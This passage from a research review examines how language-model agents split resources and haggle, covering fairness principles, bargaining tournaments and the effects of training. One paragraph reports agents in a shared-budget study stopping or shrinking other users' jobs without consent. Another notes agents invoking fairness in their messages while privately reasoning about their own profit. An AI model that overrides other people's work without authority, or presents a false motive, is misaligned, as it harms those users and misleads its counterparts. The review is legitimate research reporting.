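Agents may split equally more often because they can't trust each other's stated needs than because they haven't asked about them. An agent that says it needs 6 stone could be bluffing, and its partner can't check that claim as it can check that 5 and 5 add up to 10. This would explain why putting information in the prompt reduced halving even though agents already shared much of the same information in conversation. It would also make the equal split a focal point in Schelling's sense, which agents use to end an argument that neither can settle with facts. A direct test would count how often agents described their projects before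 agreeing on an equal split.

Halving less often didn't lead to better plans overall. When the agents could see each other's projects, they reached the highest joint reward in 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% before. They made excessive requests less often, and their joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but they also became twice as likely to repeat a mediocre division from the previous round.

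In the rounds that went best, agents often divided the materials by type. One might take all the glass and the other all the ruby. The judge found that agents had agreed to such a split in 43.9% of rounds that reached the maximum and 7.9% of those that fell short without exceeding the supply. Pairs of different models also did well. In the most competitive scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the maximum, while two copies of Sonnet earned 63.7% and two of GPT-5 mini 68.2%. Potter and colleagues found that more similar models earned more in their games, possibly because their players divided a single dollar and only had to match each other's expectations.

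Agents that represent real people may also not know what their own side wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude about their tastes for about five minutes. Agents built on Claude then traded the books on their behalf. An agent's ranking of books agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the employees' preferences, and that they traded well. Asking another agent what its side needs is of limited use if that agent has only a rough idea.

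### Which division do models call fair?

A model that divides things between other people has nothing to gain or lose, so its choice shows its standard of fairness more directly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gave this role to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The problems, which Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007, involve dividing three to six indivisible items among a few people who value them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

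Besides equal benefit and greatest total benefit, they considered two other principles. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Each of the four principles leads to a different division when one person values items X, Y and Z at 45, 20 and 35 points and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

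| First person gets | Second person gets | Points | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 45 and 40 | Envy-free |
| Z | X | 35 and 35 | Equal benefit |
| X | Y and Z | 45 and 65 | Maximin |
| X and Z | Y | 80 and 40 | Greatest total benefit |

Exactly equal benefit is wasteful here because nobody gets Y, and both people would be better off with the maximin division. But under that division the first person gets X, which is worth 45 points to them, and would prefer the second person's share of Y and Z, which they value at 55.

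People often chose the division with the smallest gap in benefit. The models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. When a problem forced a choice between the two, the models often chose an envy-free division and almost never the one with the smallest gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free answers 51.1% of the time, more often than people (43.8%). It tended to look for the single item that each person valued most and, if necessary, throw the others away, which comes close to giving everyone the same number of items. All four models and many of the people accepted waste in two of the problems, where they discarded an item that nobody valued much so that nobody would envy whoever got it.

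Some problems also included money to hand out. People used it to compensate those who had received less valuable items, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

The models' answers changed when they no longer had to construct the division themselves. Given a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the one with equal benefit. They seem to recognize this kind of fairness when they see it but have trouble finding it. Even with two people and three items, there are 27 divisions to search, because each item can go to either person or to nobody, and each further item triples the number. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason at length may well find the equal division without a menu.

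Hosseini and Khanna also tried prompts that didn't ask for fairness, and the models then mostly maximised total benefit. These results don't suggest a general preference for equal quantities. If negotiating agents behaved the same way, they would halve things mainly when they are unsure of each other's needs or can't agree, and much less when one of them can see all the values and decide. That fits the effect of showing both sides' projects in the materials game, although the two studies used different models. All four models also changed their answers when they were one of the recipients, while people's answers did not change significantly.

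### Trading chips one for one

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a trading game that was new to both. Three players start with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and 1 dollar per chip. The players take turns proposing a trade, such as four red chips for three green ones, until each has made three proposals. If both other players accept, one of them is picked at random to complete the trade. The surplus is the increase in the total value of everyone's chips.

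The 216 human participants, who received their gains in real money, mostly proposed to swap about as many chips as they asked for. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a fairness norm, and many participants said afterwards that they had tried to be fair, though more mentioned profit. But a one-for-one swap doesn't necessarily benefit both sides equally. Suppose a seller values a blue chip at 20 cents, a buyer values it at 90, and they swap it for a green chip that both value at 50. The seller gains 30 cents and the buyer 40, which is fairly even. If the seller instead values the blue chip at 45 cents, the same swap gives the seller only 5 cents, while the buyer still gains 40. Since players can count chips but can't see each other's values, one for one is an obvious rule to settle on, whether or not it is fair.

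GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro played under the same rules and starting values. They often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one. These offers weren't necessarily generous, since trading five chips worth 10 cents each for one worth 90 is profitable. But the models' proposals also tended to bring the proposer little gain, and would have left it worse off more often than people's proposals did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted the models' offers, while people's offers were rejected more often.

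In the version with three colors, GPT-4o nonetheless obtained 62% of the greatest possible surplus, and people obtained 59%. Concessions can leave the total unchanged because another player receives what one gives away. Gemini obtained 42% to 45% across the versions of the game. Agents programmed to estimate the other players' values and ask for as much as they were likely to get obtained 74% to 80%, even though those players often rejected their offers.

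The models' readiness to concede did have a drawback. GPT-4o's players often gave up chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for a better trade later. Prompting the model to write several proposals and choose among them didn't improve results much for either model. Both models are from May 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

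Each group in the experiment contained only people, only copies of one model or only programmed agents, so the experiment does not show how a conceding model would fare against a different kind of opponent. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues mixed opponents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Their agents negotiated over items that each side valued differently, so a good deal gave each agent the items it valued most. They treated the choice of negotiator as a game in which each side picks a negotiator (one of nine model variants, an agent trained by trial and error, or a simple programmed strategy) and earns whatever that negotiator obtains. They then looked for the equilibria of this game.

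OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total benefit and envy-freeness and were also the hardest to exploit, so in this game an agent could be fair without being easy to exploit. A rigid programmed strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Smithline and colleagues found that the models made fewer blatant mistakes as the prompts gave them more strategic guidance. These models are also at least one generation old, so the ranking of developers may no longer hold.

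### Dividing a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, tests much newer models. Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens for computing jobs, and the budget is too small for everything they want to run. Each researcher has an agent with information about how important that researcher's jobs are. The agents can message each other and can start, shrink or stop jobs, including other researchers' jobs. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best achievable value.

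An equal division of the tokens would waste some of them on unimportant jobs, but the agents lost far more by failing to set priorities. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value, while a single Opus 5 agent that served all the users reached 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

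Paliskara and colleagues measured how evenly the results were spread with the Jain index. If x1 to x4 are the shares of their possible results that four users obtain, the index is

(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)² / [4 × (x1² + x2² + x3² + x4²)]

The index measures how equally users benefit, comparing what they achieved rather than how many tokens they received. It is 1 when all four do equally well and 0.25 when only one user gets anything. If two users obtain 80% and two obtain 40%, it is 0.9. It doesn't depend on how much users achieve overall, so four users who each obtain 10% also score 1. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

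Opus 5 agents also never stopped or shrank another user's job without agreement or notice. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per session on average, and the GPT and Qwen agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times. Sessions with such interference usually produced more total value than sessions of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the stopped jobs were less important than those that replaced them. The users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk had not consented, and their agents had not bargained for anything in return.

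The agents did much better when one of them was responsible for the team's total. Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and instructed it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this leader, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent that served everyone. The leader also helped teams of sixteen, but they still did worse than the single agent.

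## Does the midpoint survive haggling over a price with hidden values?

A player who wants to halve 100 dollars only needs to know the total. Haggling over a price is harder because the surplus depends on two reservation prices, and each side normally knows only its own. In the bicycle example, the buyer would pay up to 120 dollars and the seller would accept 80, so a price of 100 splits the surplus equally. But the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit. If it were 90 dollars, the equal split would be at 85, and if it were 200, the equal split would be at 140, so even a seller who wants to be fair doesn't know what to ask for.

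The buyer and seller could tell each other their limits and agree on the price halfway between, but this rule rewards lying. If the buyer claims a limit of 100 instead of 120, the price falls from 100 to 90. If the seller then claims a limit of 105 instead of 80, the stated limits no longer overlap, and they may lose a deal worth 40 dollars.

But both sides can see the offers, and the price halfway between the last two stands out as a place to settle. That price splits the surplus equally only if both offers are equally far from the midpoint of the hidden values. The table shows the result for the bicycle if the buyer and seller split the difference between their opening offers.

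| Seller asks | Buyer bids | Halfway price | Seller's surplus share | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 130 | 90 | 110 | 75% | 25% |
| 146 | 90 | 118 | 95% | 5% |
| 170 | 90 | 130 | no deal | no deal |
| 130 | 70 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

If the two sides settle at the midpoint, each extra dollar in the asking price adds 50 cents to the final price, as long as the buyer's bid stays the same. A midpoint above 120 dollars loses the sale, but the seller doesn't know that limit. The buyer's best defense is an equally extreme bid. Either side can also gain later by conceding less than the other. If the seller stays at 110 dollars while the buyer moves from 90 to 100, splitting the remaining difference gives 105 rather than 100.

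Agents sometimes settle halfway between their offers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on Claude traded employees' belongings, and one of them offered a worn folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55, although it had made no lower bid. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. If the buyer's agent had bid $45 instead, the midpoint would have been $60.

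In another run of the same market, with the same two people but a weaker model selling, the bike sold for 38 dollars. The prices the two people would accept had presumably not changed, so at least one of those sales did not split the surplus equally. This single anecdote doesn't show how often agents split the difference.

### Five models haggle over 600 items

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) held a tournament between five frontier models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V3. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings, for a total of 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, some price would benefit both sides. For the other 200, the seller's minimum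 price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

The seller named a price first, and the two agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could chat freely, but an offer counted only if the agent made it through a separate command. Each side's share of the surplus could therefore be calculated exactly, without guessing whether a price mentioned in conversation was a real offer. The deal rates below cover all 400 items worth trading, and the surplus shares cover only the completed deals among them.

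| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

On average, sellers got about 63% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the seller naming the first price. The split also depended heavily on which models were bargaining. o3 got 62% of the surplus when buying from DeepSeek, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 12% when buying from o3.

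o3 differed most from the other models in its high opening price. As a seller, it opened on average at 3.04 times its reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, while the others opened at between 1.97 and 2.14 times theirs. With a reservation price of $100, o3 would ask for $304 and the others for about $200. The paper measures concessions as the fraction of the remaining distance to its own limit that an agent gives up each round. As a seller, o3 gave up 55% per round, the most of the five models. One such concession would lower its price from $304 to $192, roughly where the other sellers start, and a second would lower it to $141. As a buyer, o3 conceded the least of the five, at 47% per round.

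Despite this hard bargaining, o3 completed the most deals in both roles. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, stopped earliest, and ended with the smallest surplus share and the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues think it revealed what it was willing to pay before the seller had to work for the information, and they link the missing deals to walking away too soon. The same model did reasonably well as a seller, so conceding quickly was clearly harmful only for buyers. These are associations across five models, and they can't show that the opening price caused the result.

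Two copies of DeepSeek came closest to an equal split, with 48.5% for the buyer, while two copies of o3 left the buyer with 32%. DeepSeek also had the mildest openings in both roles, and two mild openings lead to a price near the middle without either side aiming for it, so its near-equal split isn't clear evidence of a fairness norm. DeepSeek's average also combines different results for different items, since its share as a seller against all opponents fell from 55% for the items with the lowest reservation prices to 45% for those with the highest.

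Even excellent bargainers would miss some worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both values are private and people are free to misstate them, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. Agreeing to a deal that should have failed is a more worrying error for whoever owns the goods. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

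The tournament is a poor test of how models bargain by default, because every agent received the same prompt recommending aggressive opening offers, precise numbers, pressure tactics and concessions that shrink over time. A model that usually proposes round, even compromises was therefore instructed to do otherwise. The results are better evidence of how well each model can follow this advice.

### When each side knows the other's limit

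If hidden values keep agents from an equal split, revealing them should produce one. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Two copies of a model haggled over a single good, each instructed to maximise its own gain. The copies learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed in one condition, and both reservation prices in another.

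The researchers scored each result with a version of Nash's product. If the buyer's limit is v, the seller's limit is c and the price is p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. For the bicycle, a price of 110 scores 0.75 and a price of 118 scores 0.19. These are average scores for negotiations of up to six messages.

| Model | Knows only that a good price exists | Knows both limits |
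|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The three models look much alike when the limits are hidden. When they can see both limits, GPT-6 Sol moves closer to an equal split and Grok moves far from it. Erdogan and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5.5 divides the gains symmetrically when it has exact information. A fairly even result under hidden values is therefore weak evidence of how a model would divide the gains if it could choose deliberately.

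Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 easily found a balanced price. The best offers in their negotiations were more balanced with full information than without it, but the pairs then settled on another price or failed to agree.

Calculation can explain Grok's result. The opening agent writes the first, third and fifth messages, and the sixth can only accept or reject. The fifth message is therefore an ultimatum-game offer to an opponent whose limit the opener knows. Since delay doesn't reduce the surplus, backward induction gives the opener almost all of it and predicts a score near 0, provided that the agents know how many messages remain. The balanced agreements of Claude Opus 5.5 and the high score of GPT-6 Sol are harder to explain this way, especially since the agents were told to maximise their own gain. These results are better evidence for a norm of equal division than any average from haggling with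 hidden values, though trained generosity could also produce them.

Knowing each other's exact values can also reduce the agents' total gain. In a trading game from the same paper, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 each knew only which good the other preferred. They exchanged two units of one good for two of another, which achieved the highest possible total gain. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one. That agent gained more, but the total fell to 75% of the maximum.

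Erdogan and colleagues' auctions made halving the gap a rule. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on down the list, and each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values the good at 100 dollars and the seller's cost is 60. If both name their true limits, they trade at 80. If each knows the other's limit, the seller is tempted to ask for 95 and the buyer to bid 65, and if both do so, they don't trade.

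Grok 4.7 agents realised 97% of the maximum gains when they knew only the order of the values, but 62% when they knew all the values themselves. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure fell from 95% to 64%. Opus shared evenly when it could talk to one opponent and adjust its offers, but it lost about a third of the available gains when it could name a price only once.

### Shares near half where theory predicts extremes

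Unequal patience makes it easier to test for a convention, because bargaining theory then predicts very uneven splits. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer resells goods for 60 dollars each, and the seller makes them for 30. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40, and the seller knows that both are equally likely.

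The prompt also gave both agents each side's discount factor, which is higher for a more patient side. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium that accounts for the buyer's private information. This equilibrium gives most of the surplus to the more patient side, much as Rubinstein's formula does when nothing is hidden.

| Discount factors | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Copies of one model | Flagship models from different developers |
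|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

On average, the models moved in the direction theory predicts, but less than half as far. Liang and Xu report that all nine models reached less extreme splits in self-play than predicted, which they call compression toward equal division. Who made the first offer hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Rubinstein's formula predicts a difference of about 8 points on average across the experiment's four patience settings.

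If a human norm of splitting evenly were pulling the results away from the equilibrium, it should pull them toward 50%. A rough check is to treat the buyer's share as a weighted average of the equilibrium share and some fixed share. The two self-play figures in the table fit a weight of about 39% on the equilibrium and a fixed share of about 58%. The figures for different developers' models fit a weight of about 44% and a fixed share of about 72%. Neither fixed share is 50%, but this isn't a proper test, because any two figures fit some such average exactly.

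Buyers averaged 53.5% in self-play overall, which looks closer to a norm, but that average combines some conditions that favor the buyer and others that favor the seller. Buyers would average about 43% if both players followed Rubinstein's formula exactly. The average also combines models that behave quite differently. In self-play, buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. They got 91% in games between copies of Qwen3-Max.

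When Google's models bargained with copies of themselves, each side's share of the surplus was always within six percentage points of half, which could reflect a norm. But Gemini 3 Pro's nearly even splits look like the result of two extreme opening offers cancelling out, as in the last row of the bicycle table. Its first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus for itself. Against the flagships of the other two developers, it obtained 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to the other two flagships.

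A simpler explanation for the compression is that the models take patience into account without calculating how much it matters. Errors would have a similar effect, because when theory predicts 13% there is far more room to err upward than downward. Patience, model tier, buyer type and first move together explain only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, so most of the differences between deals have other causes. Liang and Xu emphasise that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation.

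Liang and Xu did find a midpoint in one place, the opening offers of sellers who didn't know the buyer's demand. These sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. In the equilibrium, the seller instead designs its offer so that the buyer's response reveals whether demand is high or low. Choosing the middle of the two possibilities is a sensible shortcut under uncertainty, but it has nothing to do with fairness between the parties.

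The conversations are also weak evidence of a norm. Some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own profit. Limiting two copies of GPT-5 mini to numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51%. If buyers and sellers shared a firm convention of dividing equally, they should have reached a similar split whether or not they could talk.

The evidence for a convention would be clearer if many deals split the surplus exactly in half and continued to do so when the discount factors changed. The buyer would probably have to propose those deals, since only the buyer can calculate the surplus.

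### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

The folding bike was one of many goods for sale in Project Deal. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then traded in a Slack channel without further human involvement. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

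Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The average price was $18.63 when both sides used Opus and $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, although that comparison doesn't control for which items were sold.

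The employees barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. It seems that a price can favor one side quite a lot before people feel that a deal is unfair. Working out how the surplus was divided requires knowing both the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest, and most people judging a deal know at most one of them.

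Instructions had much less effect. Some people asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard, but buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay significantly less. Sellers who did so got about 6 dollars more per item sold, but almost all of this came from the asking prices they had given in the interview, which were about 26 dollars higher on average. Once Anthropic took those prices into account, the remaining effect was about 1 dollar and not statistically significant. If agents always halved the gap and bids stayed the same, asking for 26 dollars more would add 13 dollars to the price. The actual gain was only about 6 dollars, though sellers with higher asking prices may also have been selling different kinds of things.

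In Project Swap, the book exchange that followed, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. The agents traded books for books, so they had no price to split down the middle.

A competition organised by MIT researchers shows that instructions can matter when all the agents run on the same model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for agents running on GPT-4o mini. Participants could test and revise their prompts before each agent negotiated with every other. The paper analyses about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812.

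The negotiations covered the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and also compared prompts by dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, but when negotiations ended in agreement, warmer agents obtained less and dominant agents obtained more. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes. This is true of the tenancy and the job offer combined, where warm agents earned more points overall because they avoided so many failed negotiations.

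Warm agents' lower return per deal may come partly from agreements with tough opponents who would have walked away from a colder agent. Those agreements are likely to be on poor terms, so they lower the warm agents' average. A poor deal can still be better than none, but a comparison of completed deals alone doesn't account for this.

These findings may be compatible with Project Deal's. The competition had well over a hundred times as many negotiations, so it could detect much smaller effects. Its participants also tested their prompts, while Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. The competition doesn't show that instructions matter more than the model, because it used only one model.

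The success of warm agents is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure as an accommodating buyer, because warmth is a way of talking and Flash's problem was that it changed its price too quickly. An agent can be friendly and sympathetic in every message while holding its offer at $110 and waiting for the other side to propose the midpoint.

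## What do pretraining, later training and instructions each contribute?

A prompt can make an agent friendly or stubborn, but the underlying model already has tendencies from training. If it offers an even split, the cause may be the human text used in pretraining, the developer's later training, or the instructions in the prompt. Some of these are easier to change than others. A user can rewrite a prompt in a minute, and a developer can alter post-training for the next release, but developers reuse much of the same human text from one model to the next.

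Human text contains both the custom of splitting money evenly and the textbook argument for a 99-1 split, so pretraining probably teaches a model several ways to divide it. The wording of the prompt affects which one the model uses. This would help explain why offers shrank when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade.

Post-training can make one of these ways of bargaining more likely than the others. If human raters prefer considerate answers, the model learns to be considerate, which may lead it to offer an even split. Raters usually judge how a model treats its user, but in a negotiation the model may be just as considerate toward the other side's agent and get its own user a worse deal.

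Rewards for measurable success could work against this. A reward for profit favors the smallest offer the opponent will accept, while a reward for closing deals favors any offer the opponent is sure to accept, which could be half or much more. Even rewards for solving mathematics problems may matter, because they teach a model to calculate at length. Instructions can also give the model a goal, a personality or a role at the time of use. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, changing the larger Llama's role from player to adviser was enough to reverse its offers.

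### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to give a model the same division game before and after post-training. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from both points, and AllenAI publishes those of OLMo 2 from both points and from intermediate stages of post-training. OLMo 2 would be a good candidate because it offered about half in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, where sharing gained it nothing.

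A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the experimenter would have to write the game as an unfinished document, which could end with "Player A had $100 and gave Player B $", and record the probability the model assigns to each amount. If the pretrained version already favored $50, the habit of splitting evenly would have come from human text. If it spread its probability between $0 and $50 and the post-trained version favored $50, post-training would have selected one human custom out of several. If only the post-trained version gave away $70 or $80, the likely cause would be training that encouraged generosity. Both versions would need the same document, because a pretrained model may be predicting what a typical person gave while a post-trained one acts as the player.

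The other stages need similar paired comparisons. A developer would isolate the effect of a reward by training two copies of one model that differ only in what earns the reward. An experimenter would isolate the effect of an instruction by testing the same model with that instruction and with no instruction about how to behave.

In a study Affonso cites, Cheung and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to pretrained models and to versions trained on human feedback. They found that the training amplified biases such as omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Post-training can therefore strengthen a human tendency beyond its human level, but this study doesn't show whether it does so for equal division.

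### Changes between developers and generations

Most evidence about leading models comes from finished products, because their developers don't release the pretrained versions. Affonso measured how often models cooperated in ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and found that cooperation rates had moved in opposite directions for OpenAI's small models and Google's models.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
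|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

The OpenAI column mixes generation with size, since Nano models are smaller than Minis. But cooperation also fell across generations within each size, from 50.3% to 6.3% among the Minis and from 15.1% to 1.5% among the Nanos. Not all of OpenAI's recent models show this fall, since the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. However, GPT-5.4 faced only fixed strategies, while the small models also played each other, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The same difference in opponents complicates the comparison between Anthropic's two Haiku models, at about 40%, and its four larger models, at 69% to 71.5%.

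Post-training is the most plausible cause of these changes. Developers pretrain on much of the same human text, and what people write about sharing probably changed little between OpenAI releases. Models from all seven developers also performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, which suggests that they had learned much the same game theory. Affonso concludes that models get their shared competence from pretraining and their attitude to cooperation from each developer's post-training.

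The data can't prove this, as Affonso acknowledges. A new generation can differ from the last in its pretraining data, size and design as well as its post-training, and outsiders rarely know which of these changed. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the same model with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at nearly the same rate either way, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only half a percentage point. Extended thinking evidently doesn't explain gaps of 40 or 50 points, although training a model to reason might.

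Cooperation also differs from equal division. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano that always defect therefore earn equal amounts, but less than two cooperators would. Generous offers don't guarantee cooperation either. Llama 3.3 70B gave other AIs almost the whole sum in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after its opponent had defected.

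Models may cooperate more without having a kinder disposition. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine, but never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Google's newer models may therefore have become better at calculating when cooperation benefits them, which could come from reward training on reasoning problems without any training in fairness. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

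### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to haggle over the same kind of items as in their tournament. Both were released models that had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows what further training adds, not what pretraining alone contributed.

In the imitation stage, the models learned to reproduce the moves of DeepSeek-R1, which had played both buyer and seller in simulated negotiations. In the reinforcement learning stage, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a score. Each model negotiated over the same item eight times with the same hidden limits, and the training made moves from the higher-scoring attempts more likely and moves from the lower-scoring ones less likely. The score was

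0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part ranged from 0 to 1, and consistency meant not accepting or proposing terms worse than those already offered. A negotiation without a deal counted as a surplus share of 0. Bergemann and colleagues then tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

| Result | Opponent | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
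|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most conditions, including against the unfamiliar opponent. It also lowered deal rates, except for the 8B buyer, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to about 70%. That model had bargained so badly at first that imitation made it more competent overall. Reinforcement learning then returned surplus shares to about their starting levels and restored most of the lost deals.

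Bergemann and colleagues blame the score, which gave 0 for surplus to both a sensible refusal and a loss-making deal. Any deal with some profit scored higher than walking away, so the models learned to close deals. The same flaw would explain why the 8B seller went back to accepting prices below its own limit after reinforcement learning. In negotiations against o3-mini where no price could suit both sides, it did so 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

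The explanation fits the 14B seller well. Before training, it closed 97.3% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and obtained 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% of the available surplus overall. After imitation training, it closed only 49.3%. Even if it had obtained 68% of the surplus in those deals, the highest average share that any imitation-trained seller reached in any price range, its overall share would have been less than 34%. The imitation-trained seller was holding out too long, and training with the reward corrected this.

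The explanation doesn't fit the 8B buyer. After imitation, it obtained 40.8% of the available surplus in the roughly 70% of negotiations that ended in a deal, or about 28% overall. After reinforcement learning, it would have obtained only 20.4% overall even if it had closed every deal. A reward for surplus should have discouraged that drop. The parts of the score for format, commands and consistency, which could add up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points, may have had more influence on this model's training, or the training may have worked poorly.

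None of this training taught the models to split the surplus in half, although some averages come out near half. Imitation raised the 8B model's average share against GPT-4.1 from about 27% to 50.7% (40.8% as a buyer and 60.6% as a seller) by making it a tougher opponent. Any agent that bargains as well as its opponent will average about 50% over both roles, because whatever advantage it has in one role, its opponent has when they swap.

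### Fine-tuning on rational and moral preferences

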